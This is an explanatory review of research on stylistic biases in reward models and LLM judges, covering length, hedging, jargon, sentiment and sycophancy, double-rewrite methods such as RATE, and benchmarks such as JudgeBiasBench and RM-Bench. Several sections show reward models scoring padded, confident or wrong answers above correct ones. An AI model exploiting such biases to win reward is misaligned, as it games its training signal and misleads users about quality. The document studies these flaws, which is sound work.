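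A smaller bias could still be present. Suppose each extra point of positive sentiment adds 0.5 to the reward when the question is about the greatest thing and subtracts 0.3 when it is about the worst. If fitting the question matters equally in both cases, it contributes +0.4 in the first and −0.4 in the second, which leaves a bonus of 0.1 for positive words in both.

However, the assumption of equal worth is doubtful. Christian and colleagues found that the scores for "best" and "worst" were not exact opposites. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

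The models also tended to give higher scores to common words. This looks more like a bias, since being common doesn't make a word a better answer. But positive words may be more common than negative ones, so Christian and colleagues repeated the regression with sentiment held constant. For the question about the best thing, the number of models with a significant preference for common words fell from ten to two. For the greatest thing it fell from eight to five, and for the worst thing it rose from seven to eight.

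The researchers suspect that this preference comes from the language models on which developers built the reward models, since those models had seen common words more often. Some of the preference could also reflect how well a word fits the question. "War" is a more natural answer than "pestilence" to the question about the worst thing, and a list of sentiment scores doesn't capture that difference.

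### Splitting a judge's preference for length

One way to address hidden differences in content is to measure the content. Hu and colleagues tried this for GPT-4 as an LLM judge, using their split of quality into desirability and information mass.

To test the role of desirability, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions while keeping the measured amount of information roughly the same. Answers written to be lengthy and full of broad, unrelated details did substantially worse than ordinary answers, so the judge didn't reward all extra text. Answers written to be illogical or toxic also did substantially worse. In another test, telling GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

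The split explains less than it seems to, because Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. Any feature that raises this probability can count as desirable, as long as it doesn't depend on length. If an evaluator favoured answers that begin with "Undoubtedly", those answers would have high desirability by definition, and the analysis would count a bias as part of quality.

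Hu and colleagues also built a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to test models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training improved win rates on both versions, but by more on the original, so some of the apparent improvement was associated with answer length. In one example from the original benchmark, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer several hundred words longer than the one people preferred.

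Matching answers by length makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't show whether a judge would score the same content higher if it were expressed in more words. To test this, researchers need a short and a long version of the same answer.

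## Experiments that rewrite the style and keep the content

To compare a short and a long version of the same answer, researchers usually have to write one of them. They take an existing answer, change one style marker, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and score both versions with the reward model. An ordinary reward model always gives the same text the same score, so any difference between the two scores must come from the edit. The experiment doesn't need raters, and it is cheap because a language model can do the editing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60.

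Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling, tidy its layout or add a fact, and the reward model scores all of these changes together.

### The effect of one attribute

Reber and colleagues describe what such an experiment should measure with a standard idea from causal statistics, the average treatment effect. For each prompt X, imagine two responses that are identical except that Y(1) has some attribute, such as being long, and Y(0) lacks it. If R is the reward, then

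average treatment effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where E[…] is the average over all prompts and responses. The problem is that only one of the two responses exists. A dataset may contain a long answer to a question, but not the same answer in a short form.

Subtracting the average reward of the short answers in a dataset from that of the long ones is a naive way to measure the effect of length, because the difference also reflects everything that tends to accompany length. Similarly, if the negative film reviews in a dataset have more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity.

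Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it, and the two effects can differ. For example, a reward model might score a long answer much lower when it loses its details, but score a short answer only slightly higher when it is padded.

### Why one rewrite can mislead

GPT-4o can write the missing version of a response, but it doesn't follow instructions exactly. When Reber and colleagues told it to change only one attribute, it nearly always corrected typos as well.

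To measure the damage, they needed an attribute that should have no effect on the reward. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then planted typos only in the reviews that did, so that this harmless attribute came with a harmful one. One of these reviews begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". A reward model gave its three versions these scores:

- Original, which starts with a vowel and has typos: −7.6
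- Rewrite, which starts with a consonant and has no typos: −5.6
- Rewrite of the rewrite, which starts with a vowel again and has no typos: −5.6

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Reber and colleagues call this double-rewrite method RATE. It works here because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both texts being compared.

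If the attribute is worth *w* points and a pass through the rewriter adds *s* points for other reasons, a single rewrite gives an estimate of *w* − *s* when the original has the attribute and *w* + *s* when it doesn't. The double rewrite corrects this and gives *w* in both cases. Single rewrites are still right on average when half of the responses have the attribute and the rewriter improves all of them equally, because the errors cancel. They are wrong on average when rewriting improves one group more than the other, as it did for the vowel reviews.

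As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words, the naive comparison and the single rewrite both produced increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel. The estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since its scores should hardly depend on length. Film reviews were selected so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. As that share grew, the naive comparison showed a larger effect of length. The estimate from single rewrites stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the estimate from double rewrites didn't change.

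### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct effect on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it makes a review more positive as when it makes one more negative. The second is that the side effects add to the reward separately from the attribute, so correcting a typo must change the reward by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. They offer the proof only to show that the method can work, since imperfect rewrites can't be assumed to reveal a causal effect.

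The first assumption fails for hedges because the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite. Adding "I'm not sure, but I think" lengthens an answer, and removing it shortens the answer. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores, regardless of the doubt they express, will still appear to reward hedges, however many times the researcher rewrites the answer.

The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalized typos more in formal writing than in casual writing. The double rewrite would then measure the effect of formality in text without typos, which could differ from the effect of formality in the original answers.

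Both texts in a double-rewrite comparison are in the rewriter's prose. This is an advantage because reward models can respond to the writing habits of particular language models, so when a single rewrite is compared with the original, part of the gap in reward may come from the change of author. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others. In all five reward models they tested, this typicality was weakly correlated with the reward, at about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude for some language models. The disadvantage of double rewriting is that the result may not carry over to text by people or by other models.

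### Length and sentiment after rewriting

Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to several of the best public reward models of the time. Compared with the double rewrite, the naive comparison greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of positive sentiment. The researchers suggest that what people call length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

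The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations that people wrote on Reddit, with the scores of all three versions. The longer version wins all eight single-rewrite comparisons, by an average of 0.019 points, but only five of the eight double-rewrite comparisons, by an average of 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can disappear in the double-rewrite comparison.

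In another example, someone asks why shaking your arms and legs feels good after stretching. The reward model gives the original answer 0.113, a longer rewrite 0.127, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that the model prefers longer text, but comparing the two rewrites suggests the opposite. While lengthening the answer, GPT-4o also repaired a garbled phrase about "opposing muscles to contract", which may explain why both rewrites scored higher than the original.

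Long answers may still have an advantage in practice even when the double-rewrite comparison shows a small effect. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it drops some details. The second rewrite can't recover them, so it fills the space with something else. In one of the Reddit answers, it added that changing websites had been "quite a journey". For answers that started out long, the method therefore tends to compare a short text with a padded one. The result is close to the direct effect of length when the information stays the same, whereas the naive comparison also includes the value of the details that longer answers usually contain.

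However, some reward models do reward padding. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems to test a reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa. The model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when both had their usual length, but it usually scored the right answer higher when that answer was verbose.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of several newer reward models that penalised extra words in the maths test, yet its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. A naive reading of that correlation would suggest that the model prefers length. The contrast between the two tests isn't exact because their questions differ, but it is what one would expect if good answers to general questions are often long.

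The choice of method can also change how well a fix appears to work. NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. When measured with the double rewrite, the new model had reduced the effect of length by less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

### Comparing reward models with people

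Rewriting shows how a reward model responds to a style, but not whether people respond the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. It tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here meant validating the user's views. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of it, then rewrote the result to have less, and the two rewrites formed a pair. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, scored the pairs. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

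The skew rate for length (how often the longer version wins) was 60.1% for the reward models and 33.7% for people. People usually preferred the shorter version, even though longer answers tend to win in ordinary preference data. This is probably because ordinary long answers contain more information, while an instruction to lengthen an answer without changing anything else encourages padding.

The reward models showed almost no preference between versions with more and less jargon, while people preferred less. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. A sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data may explain the difference. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms and also give better answers. Those pairs would not have taught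 a reward model to penalise unnecessary jargon.

The reward models' miscalibration rate for jargon, the share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority, was above 50%. If they had chosen independently of people's votes, but with the same skew rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. Their choices on jargon were therefore practically useless for predicting which version people would prefer.

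Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper concludes that the features were nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The difference in sign seems more important, since people on average leaned slightly against features that the reward model favoured. The results also varied widely between features. For list formatting, the reward models and people largely agreed, usually choosing the list.

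People's votes on individual pairs were often unreliable. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. If they had picked between the two versions at random, they would have agreed on about 22. Raters could also declare a tie, which lowers the number expected by chance, but the agreement was clearly poor. The overall preference for shorter versions is more reliable, because 59 of the 89 majorities favored them. Some of the disagreement between reward models and people about length must be noise in the votes, and even a perfect reward model could not avoid it.

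The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by retraining. They took pairs from the training data in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen response. The average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, hardly changed.

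The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

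After retraining, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed more with people about when the longer version was better. This weakness is predictable from the training data, because a reward model can learn to penalise a feature everywhere, including where people want it, if that feature is always added to the rejected response. Penalising a feature everywhere would help most with jargon and vagueness, which people usually disliked, and least with lists, which they usually preferred.

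### Do reward models favour certainty or penalise doubt?

Suppose a reward model scores "It's definitely Canberra" one point above "I think it's Canberra". The model may be rewarding "definitely" or penalizing "I think". To find out which, a researcher also needs the score of the plain statement, "It's Canberra".

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues made this three-way comparison in 2024, using the DeBERTa reward model. They asked it about the capitals of various countries and gave it openings such as "I think it's" as the responses. The average scores were:

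- Plain statements: 4.03
- Strengthened statements, such as "I'm certain it's": 0.82
- Hedged statements: −1.86

The reward model scored the strengthened statements 3.21 points below the plain ones, and the hedged statements another 2.68 points lower. If it simply favoured assertive language, the strengthened statements would have scored highest. Extra length is unlikely to explain the hedged statements' low scores, because the same reward model favoured longer answers in Fein and colleagues' maths test.

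However, the scored responses were only openings and didn't name a city. A low score for "I think it's" might partly reflect how odd it is to stop there, and some openings could be odder places to stop than others. The test shows how one old reward model ranked some phrases, but not how much a hedge would lower the score of a complete answer.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also counted expressions of doubt (hedges) and confidence (strengtheners) in the datasets that OpenAssistant used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The raters thus had a mild bias against doubt but did not prefer strong expressions of certainty to plain statements.

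The reward model ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order as the raters, but with much larger gaps. If the 9% difference means that hedged texts won 45.5% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of about 0.18 points, while the reward model's gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.89 points. The comparison is rough because the texts in the datasets differed in many other ways, which would make any effect of hedging on the votes look smaller.

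In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to complete responses from RewardBench, after a prompt that explained the scale. Each response appeared once with a random high score (7 to 10) and once with a random low score (0 to 3), with the rest of its wording unchanged.

The two main models that Leng and colleagues tested were ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and a policy trained directly on preference pairs, which can also serve as a reward model. Both consistently preferred the high score, whether the benchmark marked the response as good or bad. When the bad response had a high score and the good one a low score, the models chose the bad response much more often than before.

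This edit is the cleanest of all those described here, but the researchers compared only high scores with low ones, not either with the same response under the same prompt without a score. Their result therefore can't distinguish whether "Confidence: 9" raised the reward, "Confidence: 1" lowered it, or both. Numbers at the end of a text can also look like grades. A reward model trained on many marked essays or product reviews might associate a high number with good work, despite the prompt.

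These experiments used models that are now several generations old. In 2026, Fein and colleagues repeated the test for hedges on newer reward models, comparing complete answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The newer models also penalised the hedge. When only the right answer carried it, the share of questions on which a reward model preferred that answer to a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

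They also tested their labels for low, medium and high confidence. For each reward model, they calculated the correlation between the confidence level it scored highest and whether it had chosen the right answer. An ideal reward model would prefer "high" only when it had chosen the right answer. The correlation was practically zero for the DeBERTa model and 0.35 for the best of the newer ones, so at least some newer reward models partly account for whether stated confidence is justified.

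These results fit a penalty on hedging better than a preference for assertive wording, but the evidence is incomplete. Only Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared all three kinds of wording, and the responses they tested were fragments. Fein and colleagues did not include a version with "definitely". Their hedge also adds seven words, which could matter for the newer reward models that score verbose answers lower. Testing a neutral opening of the same length, such as "To answer the question you asked me", would show how much of the penalty comes from delaying the answer rather than expressing doubt.

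### Finding features without a list

All of these experiments test features the researchers thought of beforehand, so a reward model could pass every test for length, hedging and tone and still reward something nobody had considered. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

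In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two responses and which one scored higher, this model lists behaviours that might account for the difference. The researchers test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scored response, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scored one, which should lower it.

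Plausible explanations often fail this check. For the FsfairX reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed the first test 46% of the time, the second 44%, and both 36%. The trained explainers did better, but even the best passed both tests only 48% of the time. If a reader compares two responses and concludes that one won because of its confident tone, that is a hypothesis, and it may be more likely to be wrong than right.

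Testing in both directions gives some protection against side effects. In the notation used above, adding a behaviour changes the reward by *w* + *s*, and removing it changes the reward by *s* − *w*. The first is positive and the second negative only if *w* is larger than the size of *s*. The check therefore rejects any behaviour whose effect is smaller than the rewriter's side effects, including some small but real biases. RATE is designed to subtract the side effects and estimate *w* itself.

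### Can a rewrite leave the content unchanged?

Even a trivial edit can change a fact. One film reviewer wrote that "my girlfriend" had brought the film round. When asked to make the review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed this to "an ex-girlfriend", and the mistake remained in the second rewrite. The reward hardly changed, so the mistake didn't distort the estimate.

Changing the sentiment of a text damages its content much more, because an opinion is part of the content. In one film review, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but left in the reviewer's rating of 2, so the rewrite contradicts itself. In Reber and colleagues' sample of chatbot answers, a list of vegetables that are "popular choices" became a list of "unpopular choices", and an answer about what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do became one about what it is "unable to" do. An apology for not understanding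 the term "task rabbit" became a cheerful explanation of it.

These changes can dominate the result. Across the ten chatbot answers printed in the paper, the positive version scores 0.020 points higher on average in the double-rewrite comparison, and the answer about the degree accounts for about a third of that difference. If the user had asked what the degree can do, the reward model was probably right to mark down a list of things it can't. Reber and colleagues' finding about sentiment is therefore weak evidence about emotional tone. A better test would keep every judgment the same and change only the warmth, for example by adding "I'm sorry to hear that" to an otherwise identical answer.

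Reber and colleagues suggest checking for imperfect rewrites by changing an attribute of a text and then changing it back. If each rewrite changed only that attribute, the second would restore the original reward. When they did this with the sentiment of chatbot answers, the distribution of rewards shifted, so something else must have changed too. But passing this check doesn't prove that the content stayed the same. The vegetable answer scored 0.109 at first, 0.090 when the vegetables were described as unpopular, and 0.107 when they were described as "unique and exciting options". The reward almost returned to its starting point, although the first rewrite made a different claim from the original.

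Removing a behaviour may also be harder than adding one, because a writer can often add a sentence without changing the rest but may have to rebuild a paragraph to take something out. In most of the tests by He and colleagues, removals changed the reward in the expected direction less often than additions. With the best explainer, removals did so 59% of the time and additions 65%. The removals could have been poorer rewrites, or the reward models may respond less to removals. If the side effects of a rewrite depend on whether it adds or removes the behaviour, RATE's first assumption fails.

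For some features, the rewriting instructions ask for different content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* made answers vague by telling GPT-4o to mention many aspects of a topic "without providing enough detail about them", and made them specific again by asking for greater depth on the most relevant aspect. The specific version should therefore contain more useful information. A reward model that prefers the vague version is making a serious mistake about quality, but this doesn't show that it prefers one style over another when the content is the same. The researchers, who knew what the experiment was about, also cast the votes for this feature themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

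The jargon rewrites have a milder version of the same problem. One instruction asked for language suited to technically proficient readers, and the other for language that non-experts could easily understand. The raters were members of the public recruited online, so they had good reason to choose the version written for them. Doctors judging medical answers might have voted differently, and it might then have looked less like a fault that the reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon.

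Hedges are the hardest style feature to separate from content, because adding "I'm not entirely sure" changes what the text says about how reliable a claim is. An experiment can still hold the claim itself fixed, as Fein and colleagues did by giving the same answer with and without the hedge. A lower score for the hedged version isn't necessarily a bias, since a reader may reasonably prefer a direct answer when it is right. But if the reward model scored hedges as signs of unreliability, it would favour the hedged version when the answer was wrong. Before any correction, the reward models they tested preferred the direct version whether the answer was right or wrong.

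## Tests in which the worse answer has the favoured style

A reward model that scores hedged answers below direct ones may still rank every right answer above every wrong one, as long as it gives more weight to correctness than to wording. Researchers test this by giving the favoured style to the worse of two answers and checking which one the model scores higher. Comparing two wordings of the same answer can't test it, because both are equally correct.

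*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which style affected a reward model's score more than correctness did. The model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66.

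The worse answer wins when the reward it gains from style, *s*, is larger than *m*, the lead that the better answer would have if the styles matched. A rewriting experiment estimates *s*. A test in which the worse answer has the favoured style estimates how often *s* is larger than *m*, so its result also depends on how well the reward model recognises the error. A style worth 0.5 points overturns a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2. A strongly biased reward model can therefore score higher on a test with obvious errors than a mildly biased one does on a test with subtle errors.

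### Giving the better response the weaker style

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, JudgeBiasBench. For each type of bias, they drew 500 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset in which people marked the better response in each pair. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then edited both responses. For the assertiveness test, for example, it made the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive, while keeping the rest as similar as possible.

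Such edits can change which response is better, so the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the edited pairs and kept only those where it agreed with the original human label. This left 291 pairs for length, 351 for assertiveness and 397 for sentiment, their term for emotional tone. The filter removed 42% of the length pairs but only 21% of the sentiment pairs, perhaps because shortening a good response often removes some of its good content.

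The filter is itself an LLM judge, so it may have removed some of the most useful pairs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a worse response because it was longer, the researchers would have discarded that pair, even though it showed the bias they wanted to measure. The benchmark could therefore understate any bias that other scorers share with Gemini.

Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining pairs, including 16 for length, 16 for assertiveness and 12 for sentiment. In 43 of these 44 pairs, they judged that the better response was still better after the edits. This is reassuring, but the samples are small, and finding no failures among the 16 length pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

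For all types of bias except length, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs in which the worse response was originally no more than twice as long as the better one. The limit comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which reported that an LLM judge became less accurate when the worse response was more than twice as long. A worse response that is 1.9 times as long still passes, so length may account for some of the errors in the assertiveness and sentiment tests.

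Park and colleagues also wrote an earlier benchmark by hand, with 80 cases covering six types of bias. They edited each case until they all agreed which response was right. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but there are only about 13 cases per type. They chose the types of bias by looking for patterns that made LLM judges fail, so the failure rate on these cases doesn't show how often judges fail on ordinary responses.

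### Length, assertiveness and sentiment

The main measure in JudgeBiasBench is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of pairs initially judged correctly that a scorer judged wrongly after the edits. The table shows this rate for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, both from the company Skywork, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, from the research institute AllenAI.

| Reward model | Length | Assertiveness | Sentiment |
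|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 12.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 15.5% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 38.2% | 20.7% | 8.6% |

Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B judged about 85% of the original length pairs correctly. After the edits, Skywork-Qwen-8B misjudged about 31 of the 248 pairs it had originally judged correctly, and AllenAI-Llama-8B misjudged about 94 of its 246. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when style and quality conflict.

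Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models. Sentiment had the lowest rate of the three markers in all seven, and length had the highest in six. The exception was GRM-Llama3-8B, which had a rate of 28.1% for assertiveness and 21.4% for length. The LLM judges varied even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same rates as the Skywork models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 66% of its correct verdicts in the length test.

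The low rates for sentiment may partly reflect the type of emotion tested. A reward model could give no extra score for obviously misplaced enthusiasm, as in the benchmark's example about decimals, and still score a sympathetic answer about an illness too highly.

The edits also change both responses at once, so the assertiveness test can't settle whether reward models favour certainty or penalise doubt.

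### How many verdicts would change anyway?

The bias sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Any rewriting can change the scores a little, so some close verdicts will change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, even if the reward model has no stylistic bias.

Suppose a reward model with no stylistic preference judges 2,500 of 3,000 pairs correctly. Rewriting then shifts its scores at random, so that 250 correct verdicts become wrong and 250 wrong ones become correct. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but its bias sensitivity rate is 10%.

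Zhou and colleagues report the changes in both directions, pooled over nine types of edit. Seven concern style, and the other two add a statement about the writer's gender or race.

| Reward model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 270 | 200 | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 288 | 243 | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 588 | 161 | 83.1% | 68.9% |

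For Skywork-Llama-8B, the edits turned wrong verdicts right nearly as often as they turned right verdicts wrong. If both changes were equally likely, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056). The model's bias sensitivity rate is 11.4%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so part of that rate may be noise from rewriting. Noise is a poor explanation for AllenAI-Llama-8B's results, because right verdicts became wrong more than three times as often as wrong ones became right.

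Subtracting one direction from the other could also hide some real bias. The filter kept only edited pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could still identify the better response, so these pairs may be easier to judge than the originals. That would correct some wrong verdicts and offset some of the errors caused by style. Skywork-Llama-8B still appears to have a small bias, since the better response's average score lead shrank by about 7%, compared with 36% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

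The pooled counts can't show how much of any one marker's result is noise. The 38.2% rate for length is too high to dismiss as noise, but the sentiment rates of 4.7% to 8.6% might be mostly noise. Researchers could measure the noise with a control in which Gemini paraphrases both responses without changing their style, then count how many verdicts change.

### Long or hedged correct answers

In their length test, Fein and colleagues changed only the correct answer. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solve school maths problems 100 times each, then took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The reward models had to choose between the incorrect solution and either the concise or the verbose correct one.

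The hedging test used short answers to questions from four datasets. It compared a direct wrong answer with the right answer, which was either stated directly or preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer in the maths test, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on average when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer | Loss from hedging |
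|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |

DeBERTa probably scored 83.7% when the solutions got longer because it was choosing the longer text, not because it had become good at maths. The test didn't include verbose wrong solutions, but DeBERTa would presumably have preferred those to concise right ones too.

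The four newer reward models were less accurate when the right solution was verbose, which Fein and colleagues attribute to overcorrection for length bias in training. The padding may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, since a small model wrote it and could have introduced mistakes or awkward passages.

AllenAI-Llama-8B seems to have opposite length biases in the two studies. In JudgeBiasBench, it often preferred the worse response when that response was longer. In the maths test, its accuracy fell by 25 points when the right answer was longer. This may be because the JudgeBiasBench edits shortened the better response and may have removed useful details, while the maths edits padded a solution that was already complete. Length may also affect the model's scores differently in maths than in general conversation. In either case, a single number for its length bias would be misleading.

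The average loss from hedging was 22.6 points, or about 26 with DeBERTa excluded. A loss of this size often put the wrong answer first. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice school maths, and 66.8% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of quiz questions with plausible wrong answers.

In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, the same reward model changed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts in the assertiveness test. Fein and colleagues used very short answers, so the hedge made up seven of the eleven words in a sentence like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." In a response of several paragraphs, a reward model has much more text to judge besides the hedge. The loss of 22.6 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of one cautious phrase in a typical chatbot answer.

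Some of this penalty may be reasonable. Fein and colleagues compared direct and hedged versions of the right answer, separating questions where a reward model had ranked the answers correctly from those where it hadn't. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the direct version 85% of the time when its ranking was correct, but only 24% when it was wrong. Favouring the hedge where its rankings were wrong is closer to calibration than to a bias against doubt. On the multiple-choice maths questions, however, it preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both cases.

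### Crossing style with correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues designed RM-Bench to compare every combination of style and correctness. For each prompt, they produced a right and a wrong response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain text, and a detailed text with Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons:

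- Easy: in three pairs, the right response is more elaborate.
- Normal: in three pairs, both have the same style.
- Hard: in three pairs, the wrong response is more elaborate.

The benchmark covers chat, maths, code and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and picked one correct and one incorrect answer. In the safety pairs, the better response either refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

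*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on content should do well on all three groups, while one that relies on length or Markdown will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. The table shows the accuracy of several models, with the first two results taken from the original paper and the rest from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
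|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The 2024 Skywork model had the best overall accuracy in the original study but scored below chance on the hard pairs. By 2025, a Skywork model with about the same number of parameters got 86.5% of the hard pairs right, though this was still 8.5 points lower than its accuracy on the normal pairs. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge called JEV had a similar drop of 8.8 points. Models called Laya scored only 34–41% on the hard pairs and 59–62% on the easy ones, so they relied more on style than on content.

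Hard accuracy alone can be misleading, because a program that always picked the plainer response would get every hard pair right and every easy pair wrong. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which did better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, may have had a mild bias of this kind. Shinoda and colleagues found that existing corrections for stylistic bias raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy, so hard accuracy can rise because a model has come to prefer the opposite style.

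Accuracy also varies widely between subjects. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models from several developers, which averaged 52.5% on the hard pairs. The models scored 84.7% on safety, but only 40.9% on maths, 32.4% on code and 26.1% on chat. Without the safety pairs, the average would be about 37%. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer is probably easier for reward models than spotting one wrong fact or a faulty line of code.

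In the hard pairs, the length gap between right and wrong responses is also much larger in chat than in code. In chat, the short right answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong answers average 406 in plain text and 489 with Markdown. In code, the short right answers average 503 tokens, and the detailed wrong ones 623 in plain text and 658 with Markdown. The low scores for chat therefore come from a far greater contrast in length.

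The two answers in such a test probably also differ in content. A 400-token answer with one factual error may contain several correct and useful facts that a correct 40-token summary leaves out. If correctness must come first, the reward model should still score the summary higher. But some users might choose the longer answer, so failing the test doesn't show that the reward model gives length more weight than people do.

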